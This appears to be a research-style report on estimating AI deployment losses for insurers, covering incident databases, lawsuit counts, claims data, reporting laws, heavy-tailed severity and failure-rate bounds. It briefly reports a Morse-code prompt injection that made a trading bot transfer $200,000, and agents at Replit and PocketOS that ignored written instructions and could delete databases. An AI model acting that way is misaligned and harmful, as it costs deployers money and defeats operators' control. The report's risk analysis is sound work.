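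Testing each agent alone, even with varied tests, will miss dependence that develops when agents communicate. OpenAI's agents were in separate test environments and were not supposed to share anything. A company whose agents can write to the same files or message channels should therefore test them together and count each group as one trial.

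## What the incident records count and what they miss

A company can test its own agents, but it needs shared records to learn how often similar systems cost other companies money. Several such records exist, but a row represents something different in each.

Editors of the AI Incident Database collect public reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. The OECD's *AIM* automatically monitors news about AI incidents and hazards. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries. Testudo, a startup that sells AI liability insurance, counts lawsuits. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published Testudo's figures, and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports them. Other evidence comes from insurers' claims, surveys,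 and reports that companies must make by law.

| Record | What one row is | Size and latest date | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near harm from an AI system in use | Numbered up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | Only if a news report gives an amount |
| OECD monitor | A news event classified as an incident or a hazard | About 19,533 in early December 2026 | A type of harm, but no amount |
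| MIT tracker | An AI Incident Database entry with added ratings | No incidents of its own; update of June 2026 | A severity rating |
| Testudo's count | A US lawsuit related to generative AI | Over 700 from 2020 to 2025 | None in the published figures |
| Insurers' claims | A demand for payment under a policy | No public total for AI | Yes, if the insurer pays |
| Gallagher's survey | One company's answers | 1,250 companies, published by March 2026 | None; it asked about risks |
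| Reports required by law | An incident above a legal threshold | Mostly confidential | Little; the focus is on physical and public harm |

### Databases built from news

The OECD monitor grows by about 30 entries a day and the AI Incident Database by about two, mainly because they differ in what they include. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses language models to sort news events automatically, and it keeps both incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly do so. Its entries dated 1 December 2026 include two that had caused no losses, a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse.

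The monitor can also count one event twice. Its software is likely to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a new event. Two entries for the same day, 1 December, also seem to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them includes a British test in which nobody attacked a real company. The OECD doesn't verify the news stories.

People choose what goes into the AI Incident Database, so its growth depends partly on what they decide to research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries from May through July 2026, compared with Atherton's count of 108 for November through January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and then worked backward through the local press. Other new entries describe incidents from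 years ago, including an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often incidents occur.

Most entries are also irrelevant to a deployer's losses. Of the 148, Atherton puts 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and 19 under errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records. Scams and political fakes make up 52. In one of the 11, a prompt injection, somebody reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. Many of the other amounts in the entries' titles are scam victims' losses.

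The MIT tracker adds severity ratings, but these are hard to assign consistently. In a pilot study, two experts rated ten kinds of harm in each of ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, so automatic rating may be no worse than human rating. But the ratings don't measure losses in dollars, and adding the tracker's incidents to the database's would count them twice.

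According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, the AI Incident Database's yearly counts are probably too low, and the counts for past years change as editors add older cases.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit is more serious than a typical news story because somebody thought the allegation was worth the cost of filing. But the published totals depend heavily on which suits count as AI suits.

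*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against US businesses in 2025. Testudo's total for six years is just over 700. Trout and colleagues removed duplicates from a George Washington University database, kept only cases involving generative or frontier AI, and ended up with 173 suits filed from 2023 through 2025.

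Testudo's best-known figure is 978% growth from 2021 to 2025. CSIS applies this to the cumulative total, which would mean that about 65 of the 700 suits had been filed by the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. The count must therefore use a broad definition of generative AI. Patent and copyright claims, which are unrelated to the failures a deployer would want to price, also make up 23% of the count.

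Ross (2026) reports that Testudo's software scans US litigation data to find where liability is coming from. A rising case count helps Testudo's insurance business. That is no reason to reject the count, but to use it, an analyst would need the list of cases.

None of these totals includes what the defendants paid. Trout and colleagues note that many cases settle out of court and that suits often resolve months or years after the incident. Charlotin's collection of decisions on invented citations avoids part of this problem because a court has already ruled in each case, but it covers only one kind of error.

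### Claims and surveys

Unlike the other records, insurers' claims files include the amount somebody actually paid. But a loss appears in them only if the company has a policy that covers it, the loss exceeds the deductible, and the company files a claim. An analyst can then find it only if the insurer recorded AI as the cause.

Cyber insurance suggests how much these conditions filter out. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. By those estimates, total losses are 10 to 100 times what insurers pay. Even for companies with cyber insurance, it covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach.

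The fraction for AI could be lower still. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, reports that in 329 of them, or 92%, no standard cyber control would have prevented or much reduced the harm. A fabricated legal citation, for example, doesn't require anyone to break in. This doesn't prove that cyber policies would refuse to pay in 92% of cases, because a policy may cover harm that security controls can't prevent. But it suggests that most of these incidents are unlike the events cyber insurers usually record.

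Surveys give a very different impression from incident records. In Gallagher's survey, 57% of companies named AI errors, misinformation and hallucinations as a key risk, 56% named legal and reputational risks, and 55% named data protection and privacy violations. These percentages measure concern, and a company can worry about hallucinations without having lost money to them. Insurers know little more. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and, according to CSIS, said their answers were based on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases".

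Asking about actual losses would still produce much higher figures than counting claims. Suppose a hypothetical survey of 1,000 insured companies finds that 400 lost money to an AI failure last year:

| Hypothetical companies | Number |
|---|---|
| Lost money to an AI failure | 400 |
| Lost more than the cost of some staff time | 100 |
| Lost more than their deductible | 40 |
| Had a policy that covered the loss, and claimed | 15 |
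| Had an insurer that recorded AI as the cause | 5 |

The share of companies with a loss would be 40% in the survey and 0.5% in the claims file, and both figures would be correct. The survey figure is better for a company planning its own budget, if the answers are honest and the companies that replied resemble those that didn't. The claims figure is closer to what an insurer needs, but it omits the ten claims recorded under other causes.

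### What companies have to report

The AI reporting duties in force in the EU and California fall on the companies that develop the most advanced models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's separate duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone the rules that define those systems until December 2027.

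Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents are extreme events, such as a developer losing control of a model and causing death or injury as a result. According to CSIS, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

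These reporting duties will hardly help anyone estimate a deployer's ordinary losses. An airline whose chatbot invents a refund policy doesn't have to tell any of these authorities what the mistake cost. Trout and colleagues expect that much of the EU data will be available only to regulators. California's office is due to publish anonymized summaries from 2027, but the thresholds are so high that the summaries may contain very few cases.

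### Why a doubled count proves little

A public count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents recorded

The left side is public. On the right, a deployer wants to know the middle term, and the other two are mostly unknown.

An incident is recorded only if somebody first notices it. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent often fails silently, continuing to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. The company then has to recognize that the AI caused the problem, and either the company or somebody else has to disclose it. Finally, a journalist has to report the incident or an editor has to add it to a database.

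Here is a hypothetical group of companies that use AI equally heavily in both years:

| Hypothetical step | First year | Second year, press attention doubles | Second year, failure rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss events | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The company notices (60%) | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| It attributes the loss to AI (50%) | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| The loss becomes public (10%) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
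| A database picks it up | 15 (half) | 30 (all) | 30 (half) |

The database grows from 15 entries to 30 in both cases. It would also reach 30 if the companies used AI twice as much while failure rates and press attention stayed the same. A reader could not tell from the database alone which of these had happened.

The OECD partly adjusts for media attention by dividing incidents and hazards by all AI news, and this share has fallen. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. But the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much AI is used. If stories about chip sales and product launches double the total while incident coverage stays the same, the share halves even though no system has become safer.

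Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases their records miss by checking how much two sets of records overlap. Suppose one hypothetical database contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 30 appear in both. The second database then contains 15% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, there are 150 / 0.15 = 1,000 in total, and 680 are in neither database. This works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. AI incident databases draw on the same news, so they overlap more than independent databases would, and the estimate comes out too low. TIME reports that Simon Mylius, who worked on the MIT tracker, is helping to develop a framework for AI incidents that borrows from disease surveillance.

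Incident records don't show how much language models are used. Model developers and deployers know how many conversations and tasks their systems handle, but they publish only scattered figures.

### The incident-to-usage index

The most serious public attempt to add the missing measure of use is an index built by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The 80% fall in incidents per unit of use comes from this index, and Trout and colleagues published its details in July 2026.

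The incident side of the index averages four series:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures on user complaints, content moderation and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- the 173 lawsuits

The researchers measure usage with five series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens (small pieces of text) processed by models, and business spending on model access. They give business spending double weight because the other four mostly reflect consumers. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year.

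From a base of 1 in 2023, the incident index rose to 3.77 by 2025 and the usage index to 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage was therefore 3.77 / 19.26, or 19.6% of its 2023 level, a fall of 80.4%. Incidents grew by an average of 94% a year (√3.77 − 1) and usage by 339% (√19.26 − 1), which the report rounds to 100% and 350%. The rounded rates give nearly the same result, (2 / 4.5)² or 19.8%, so the headline arithmetic is right.

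The researchers removed each series in turn to test how much the result depends on any one source. The ratio for 2025 then ranged from 11.2%, without ChatGPT's weekly users, to 30.9%, without the AI Incident Database, a fall of between 69% and 89%. They also removed every pair of series, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases.

The exception deserves more weight than the 35 to 1 split would give it. It leaves out the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so the incident index uses only the two companies' own figures and reaches 145.8. Divided by the same usage index, that would be more than a sevenfold rise in incidents per unit of use. Trout and colleagues attribute this at least partly to missing data, because only OpenAI's series has any usable figures for 2023. They are probably right, but the fall in incidents per unit of use still depends on news reports and lawsuits.

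The sensitivity figures also don't follow from the method as described. If four positive numbers average 3.77, removing one can't raise the average above 5.03. With three numbers, the limit is 5.66. Yet the incident index rises to 5.94 without the AI Incident Database. The researchers probably had to adjust for the series that start after 2023, but the appendix doesn't explain how.

Removing series can't reveal an error that most of them share. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing, because AI failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. If the sources together had recorded half of all incidents in 2023 and a tenth in 2025, the drop in coverage alone would account for the entire 80% fall.

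Other biases work in the opposite direction. The companies' figures include harms they prevented, and they rise when a company invests in better detection. The full index fell by an average of 56% a year, but the only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. OpenAI may have improved more than this if better detection raised its figures, but the public figures aren't enough to tell.

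Trout and colleagues list most of these problems themselves. They consider three annual data points too few to establish a trend statistically, and they call the incident index a very noisy signal because it mixes actual harms, attempted misuse and unproven allegations. They conclude only that usage is growing much faster than incidents, and they say nothing about the absolute level of risk or the size of losses. This evidence doesn't justify cutting a deployer's own estimate by 80%. A banned account isn't a loss to a retailer with a support chatbot, and none of the four series counts that retailer's losses.

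### Proposals for shared reporting

Reports from CSIS and from Trout and colleagues both propose a voluntary, anonymous incident database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with mandatory reporting for severe incidents. CSIS calls the agreement on incident reporting among industry, academic critics and others "remarkable". The two reports aren't independent, though, because the nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS research and employs one of Trout's coauthors.

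The voluntary part follows the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, many of them about near misses. NASA removes identifying details, and people who report get some protection from penalties. CSIS wants to offer AI companies confidentiality and a legal safe harbor in return for reports.

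Cyber law is the precedent for requiring companies to report severe incidents. Starting with California, US states required companies to disclose data breaches, and federal securities rules and EU law later added other disclosure duties. Trout and colleagues doubt that AI developers would disclose embarrassing near misses without a similar obligation. They cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

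Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool their claims data, as major cyber insurers began to do in 2021 through a company called CyberAcuView. US antitrust law already allows such sharing, so the main obstacle is that each insurer hopes its own data will give it a pricing advantage. The researchers expect that advantage to be brief in AI because the data goes out of date within months, which also makes the pool less valuable unless insurers contribute quickly.

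Both reports argue that AI incidents are less sensitive than cyber incidents, because news of a hallucination doesn't help an attacker. That is true of hallucinations, but a prompt injection that has worked once often works again, as Dziemian and colleagues found. A database that published the text of successful attacks would therefore help people repeat them. It would have to withhold the details until companies had fixed their systems, as with software flaws.

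Trout and colleagues propose that each report include the cause, the type of system and the estimated loss, among other fields. Consistent loss records would improve on the public databases, but the proposed fields don't include how much the company used the system. Actuaries can't estimate base rates without that figure, though CSIS expects them to begin once enough incidents accumulate. In one of the precedents in the July report, insurers and anesthesiologists pooled malpractice claims to find safer practices, and patient deaths fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The claims helped explain why patients died, but calculating those rates also required a count of the patients who received anesthesia.

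Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage data from model providers, but for setting premiums rather than for the incident database. Adding usage data to the database would require companies to report even when nothing had gone wrong. Suppose 50 companies each reported their number of agent tasks and every loss above $1,000, and together they had eight losses in two million tasks, or four per million. If only the companies with losses reported, the database would contain the same eight losses but omit most of the two million tasks.

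## The size of losses and the weight of rare large ones

Eight losses in two million tasks could have cost those 50 hypothetical companies a little over $8,000 in total, or many millions. Few deployers have enough losses of their own to estimate severity, so they have to use figures from other kinds of loss. This is easier to do for one type of cost at a time, because the same failure can resemble a data breach in one respect and a lawsuit over bad advice in another.

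| Cost to the deployer | Closest non-AI record | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Response and repair | Data breaches and IT outages | Working out why a model acted as it did |
| Refunds | The company's own customer-service records | One wrong answer given to thousands of customers |
| Legal defense | Professional error and defamation suits | The first cases on a new legal question |
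| Damages and settlements | The same suits | Disputes over who is responsible for an agent |
| Fines | Data-protection penalties | New AI rules with few penalties so far |
| Lost business | Outages, for sales missed during downtime | Customers who stop trusting the company's AI |

Data breaches are the best match for language model failures. When a planted instruction makes an email assistant forward customer records, the company has to investigate, notify people and perhaps pay for credit monitoring, just as it would if a hacker had copied the files. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes a breach at a smaller company that lost data on more than 4 million people. The insurer paid $4.7 million, including $2.4 million for notification and $1.2 million for credit monitoring. Those two costs made up over three-quarters of the total and depended on the number of people affected,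 so a similar breach at a company with 40,000 customers would have cost far less.

Tricking an agent into paying the wrong account most closely resembles business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier and redirects a payment. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), an analysis of about 70,000 US cyber insurance claims, found that the median loss from these frauds was in the mid-$50,000s, but that losses occasionally reached $10 million.

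A chatbot's bad advice can do the same harm as an employee's, so professional error claims are a reasonable guide to damages. Law firms can use the court sanctions for invented citations directly. Claims against software suppliers are less useful because, as Trout and colleagues point out, conventional software usually does one bounded job predictably, while people can ask an agent for almost anything. For defamation, the analyst should use what defendants paid and ignore demands like Wolf River's, because the two can differ greatly. Chubb describes privacy claims over website tracking that could have cost a policyholder more than $40 million but settled for about $6.5 million.

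Fines and lost business are the hardest costs to borrow from data on breaches. Verizon's data include fewer than 50 cases with penalties or fines. Lost business is a large part of the cost of a breach. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), lost business and detection and escalation together account for about $3.18 million of the $4.99 million average in IBM's latest study (2026). But customers who leave after a breach are worried about their data, and there is little reason to expect a chatbot's wrong answer to drive away a similar share of customers.

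### Whose losses the averages describe

IBM's average covers 602 organizations worldwide that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The study excluded breaches of fewer than 2,590 or more than 115,380 records. Chubb's figures cover its own policyholders, and Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses losses that became public through lawsuits, company filings and similar records.

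| Source | Whose losses | Typical loss | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | US cyber insurance claims, 2019 to October 2025 | Median $83,000 | Top 2.5% above $5 million |
| Cyentia Institute | Publicly reported incidents, 2015 to 2024 | Median $603,000, mean $14 million | Top 5% above $32 million |
| Chubb | US policyholders with revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | Mean $4.4 million | Not given |
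| IBM | 602 organizations that had a breach | Mean $4.99 million | Not given |

IBM's average is 60 times Verizon's median, and only about one in 40 of Verizon's claims is as large as IBM's average. Both figures can be right, because IBM counts lost business that a policy may not cover and leaves out the smallest breaches, while Verizon's claims include many from small companies. Verizon's figures are also minimums, because they omit whatever the policies didn't cover. Verizon chose not to publish its average but describes it as a seven-figure sum. Only 10% of its claims exceed $920,000, so fewer than one in ten is as large as that average.

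Losses depend heavily on a company's size. Verizon's median loss is $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. The difference is greater for large losses, with the top 2.5% starting at about $1 million for the smaller companies and $22 million for the larger ones. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. If a business with $20 million in revenue used IBM's average, it would plan for a loss of a quarter of its annual revenue. Among the small businesses in Verizon's data, the top 2.5% of losses start at only about 7% of revenue.

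Trends also differ by company size. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the average claim from Chubb's largest US policyholders rose from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, while the average for companies with revenue below $100 million fell from about $215,000 to $142,000. The largest companies also made fewer claims, down from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies. Multiplying claim frequency by the average claim gives a cost per policy for these companies of about $336,000 in 2024 and $441,000 in 2025, an increase of 31%.

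Risk & Insurance's *US Cyber Breach Costs Hit Record $10.2 Million* (2026) compares Chubb's $4.4 million for large US companies with about $2.2 million for large companies in Europe and the UK, where lawsuits are rarer. But Chubb's revenue threshold for a large company is $500 million for European companies and $1 billion for American ones, so size may explain part of the gap. The $10.2 million in the headline is not based on Chubb's claims. It is IBM's US average from 2025, which Chubb quotes in its introduction.

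### Heavy tails

Cyentia Institute's mean is 23 times its median. A gap this wide suggests a heavy tail, in which rare, very large losses make up much of the total. The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

The tail index α determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower α means a heavier tail. When α is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. The median is m × 2^(1/α), and the mean is α × m / (α − 1) when α is above 1.

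| Hypothetical losses with a $10,000 minimum | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $15,900 | $18,800 | $20,000 | $26,900 |
| Mean | $30,000 | $110,000 | infinite | infinite |
| One loss in 100 exceeds | $215,000 | $658,000 | $1 million | $7.2 million |
| Share of the total from the largest 1% | 22% | 66% | undefined | undefined |

Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the median loss by only 18% but nearly quadruples the mean. At α = 1, the mean becomes infinite because large losses no longer become rare fast enough to offset their size. Losses between $10,000 and $100,000 then contribute about $23,000 to the mean, as do losses between $100,000 and $1 million and those in every further tenfold range. The variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or less, so the variance formula for a year's total losses can't be used for any column in the table.

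A company's own records can easily lack the large losses that contribute most to the mean. With α = 1.1, losses above $1 million contribute about $69,000 of the $110,000 mean, yet a company with 100 recorded losses has a 53% chance of having none that large. Its recorded losses would then average about $41,000, and nothing in its records would show that this figure was too low.

Martin Eling and coauthors estimate that cyber losses are even heavier-tailed than that, with a tail index between 0.6 and 0.7, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024). Losses in other kinds of insurance can also be heavy-tailed, with an index of around 0.9 for one French insurer's marine losses. As a rough check, a Pareto curve through Verizon's thresholds for the top 10% and top 2.5% of claims has an index of about 0.8.

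These estimates are less reliable than they look. Only 3,792 of the 132,126 events recorded in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) had both a loss amount and the company details the researchers needed. Cyentia Institute's figures come from a later version of the same commercial database, so the two sources are not independent. Mixing small and large companies also makes the tail of the loss distribution look heavier than it would be for any one company.

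The choice of curve can also determine whether the estimated average is finite. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) estimates a Pareto index of 0.74 from insurance claims, though it measures how many companies each event hit rather than what any one company lost. An index that low implies an infinite mean, but a lognormal curve, which always has a finite mean, fit the same data about as well.

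Bankruptcy limits how much a company can lose, but the average loss is still hard to estimate. With α = 0.7 and a minimum loss of $10,000, the mean is about $241,000 if no loss can exceed $10 million, and about $1.03 million if the limit is $1 billion. The estimate then depends more on the analyst's assumption about the largest possible loss than on all the ordinary losses on record.

### When the analyst picks the maximum

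A triangular distribution assigns zero probability to any loss above its maximum, and its mean is the average of its minimum, most likely value and maximum. Moulton and colleagues used one with a maximum of $500,000 for leaked personal data. Its mean is $185,000, of which the maximum contributes $167,000. A maximum of $5 million would have raised the mean to $1.685 million, even with the same minimum and most likely loss.

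A fixed maximum can make ordinary losses look too large while ruling out extreme ones. Suppose a company's true losses follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1. Its analyst models them with a triangular distribution whose minimum and most likely value are both $10,000 and whose maximum is $658,000, the 99th percentile of the true losses. The triangular distribution's median is about $200,000, more than ten times the true median, and its mean is $226,000, about twice the true mean. But the simulation will never produce a $5 million loss, although about one in 930 true losses is at least that large.

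A PERT distribution also produces no losses above its maximum, though the maximum has a weight of only one-sixth in its mean. An analyst who prefers these simple distributions should at least rerun the simulation with a maximum ten times as high. If the average or the one-in-200-year loss changes a lot, the original result depended mostly on the analyst's guess at the maximum.

### Are AI losses becoming heavier-tailed?

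Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails" in AI losses. Their evidence is mainly a sequence of cases, from Air Canada's invented refund policy through Wolf River's suit against Google to wrongful-death suits. They think each wrongful-death suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite experiments in which AI capabilities improved faster than reliability. They conclude only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the worst outcomes.

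The cases are weak evidence that the distribution has changed. The first amount is an award of C$812 that a deployer had to pay, the second is a disputed demand, and the third is a forecast of settlements. The largest known loss also tends to grow as losses accumulate, even if nothing else changes. In the Pareto example with α = 1.1, the median of the largest loss is about $920,000 for 100 losses and about $7.5 million for 1,000. AI use has grown so fast that larger record losses were likely even without a change in the distribution.

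A better reason to expect larger losses is that companies are giving agents more authority. But larger losses do not necessarily mean a heavier tail. If every loss doubled, α would stay the same. Verizon's figures for ordinary cyber claims illustrate the difference. From 2019 to 2024, the median rose from about $60,000 to $110,000, the top-10% threshold from $435,000 to $1.05 million, and the top-2.5% threshold from $2.44 million to $5.14 million. The top-2.5% threshold was 5.6 times the top-10% threshold in 2019 and 4.9 times in 2024, so by this measure the upper tail did not become heavier even though losses grew.

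The same check for AI would need dollar losses from similar systems in two periods, counted above the same threshold. The standard error of an estimated tail index α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 100 large losses in each period, a fall in α from 1.5 to 1.1 would be just over two standard errors of the difference, barely enough to detect. With 25 in each period, the same fall would be about one standard error.

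Researchers would also have to check that reporting hadn't changed. The Cyentia Institute found a growing cluster of small losses in its data and suggests that new disclosure laws may have brought minor incidents into the public record. Each cause of loss needs a separate check, since the 90th-percentile loss from ransomware rose from $5 million to $27.6 million between 2008 and 2024, while that from other system intrusions fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), however, fits one severity distribution to several years of cybercrime complaints, partly because the statistical properties of the loss amounts were stable over time.

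### Harms that resist a price

Some failures have no obvious dollar value. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for comparing ways of deploying language models, propose pricing only harms that have a defensible common unit, such as a mistaken refund, wasted staff time or a contractual penalty. The expected cost of a request is then

model use + retries + human review + sum of (probability × cost) for each priced failure

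The company leaves out of the monetary total harms such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data. It ranks these harms by severity and sets a maximum probability for each, which it must not exceed even to save money elsewhere. Abbas and colleagues argue that adding a severity score to an amount of money would give a number with no meaningful unit.

They also count harm to users and third parties, so their costs are broader than a deployer's severity. They warn that leaving out this harm can make a system look efficient because "the people it harms are cheap to compensate". They would count only the net damage from a mistaken refund, since the customer still has the money, but in the company's own budget the whole refund is a loss.

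Ranking harms is not enough, because a budget needs a single dollar figure and an insurance policy needs a dollar limit. Even a company that refuses to price a harm implicitly values it when deciding how much to spend on preventing it. If a company spends $50,000 a year to cut the annual probability of a severe error from 2% to 1%, and considers the money well spent, it has valued avoiding that error at $5 million or more.

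The two approaches are compatible if the company separates the harm from what the harm costs it. Suppose a clinic's assistant has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a severe clinical error, and the clinic expects such an error to cost it $3 million in legal fees and damages. The clinic should budget $3,000 a year for this. But that figure is almost no help in deciding whether patients should face the risk, which is the purpose of the probability limit. The clinic should not set that limit alone because, as Abbas and colleagues point out, the operator benefits from a loose one.

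### Limiting the largest loss

A deployer can sometimes reduce the effect of the tail instead of estimating it better. If the company in the Pareto example with α = 1.1 could prevent any loss from exceeding $1 million, the cap would affect only 0.6% of its losses but lower the average from $110,000 to about $47,000. With α = 1.5, the same cap would lower the average only from $30,000 to $28,000. A cap also makes the estimate less sensitive to the tail index. With α = 0.7, where the uncapped mean is infinite, the capped average would be about $109,000.

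Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can help set such a cap. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require it. To estimate severity, testers should look for the most expensive thing the agent can do, including with credentials that nobody meant to give it. At PocketOS, a test like this might have found the credential that could delete the database and its backups. Testing doesn't prevent losses by itself, but it would give an analyst a better-supported maximum than a guess. The true maximum could still be higher, because testers may miss worse outcomes.

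A cap on losses has to come from a control the agent can't override, such as a payment limit at the bank or a backup it has no permission to delete. Written instructions should have stopped the Replit and PocketOS agents, but didn't. Abbas and colleagues suggest separating language from authority, so that an assistant may draft a refund explanation but can't issue the refund without a separate check.

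Limits should apply to an agent's total payments as well as to each payment. A hypothetical agent with a $500 limit per refund could still pay out $500,000 over a weekend by approving 1,000 bad requests. Adding a daily limit of $10,000 would cap the weekend total at $20,000. Neither limit caps the cost of a lawsuit, and a chatbot that only answers questions has no payments to limit. To reduce the largest losses from such a chatbot, the company would have to restrict the subjects it can discuss or have a person check answers that customers might rely on for expensive decisions.

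## Estimating a failure rate from few or no observed failures

A company that has capped its largest loss still needs to know how often losses will happen. If its system works well, the company may have run thousands of tests without seeing a failure. Dividing zero failures by 10,000 tests gives a failure rate of zero, and therefore an expected annual loss of zero. Both estimates are almost certainly too low.

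### What zero failures rule out

Suppose each test fails independently with probability p. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

For 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03%. If customers used a system 5 million times a year, 10,000 tests without a failure would be compatible with up to 1,500 failures a year.

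Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use such bounds for complications that haven't yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). The rule also gives the lowest failure rate a test is likely to detect. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI sampled about 100,000 conversations. They note that a failure has at least a 95% chance of appearing in the sample only if its true rate is about 0.003% or more.

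The bound means that if the failure rate were 0.03% or higher, 10,000 tests would all pass at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.03%. Shorter runs without a failure are common even when failures are not especially rare. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing the 299 trials that would support a bound of 1%.

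In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering language and revised their output until it conformed to the rules. All 604 cases eventually succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. At 5 million uses a year, a failure rate that high would mean about 25,000 failures.

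The hypothetical maintenance agent would have to complete 1.5 million tasks without a permanent data loss to support a bound of two in a million, the rate assumed for it. That would take 150 years at 10,000 tasks a year.

These bounds assume the tester notices every failure. If an automatic checker catches only 80% of them, the bound for 10,000 clean tests rises from 0.03% to 0.0375%, or 1,875 failures a year.

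### Choosing a prior

A budget needs an expected number of failures, not just an upper bound. A Bayesian analyst gets one by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the failure rate might be before any tests, and updating it with the results. The usual prior for a failure rate is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After s failures in n tests, the expected failure rate is

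(s + a) / (n + a + b)

The prior has the same effect as adding *a* failures and *b* successes to the record. Laplace's rule, which Moulton and colleagues used for their attack tests, sets both to 1, which gives every failure rate equal weight before testing. The Jeffreys prior sets both to ½, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% than to rates in between.

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Expected failures in 5 million uses, Laplace | Jeffreys | Simple proportion |
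|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 750 | 500 |
| 20 | 10,500 | 10,250 | 10,000 |

After 20 failures, the two priors give estimates within about 2% of each other. With no failures, the estimate is roughly 500 × a, so it depends almost entirely on the prior. An analyst who set a to 0.1 would expect 50 failures, and the tests could not show that this was wrong.

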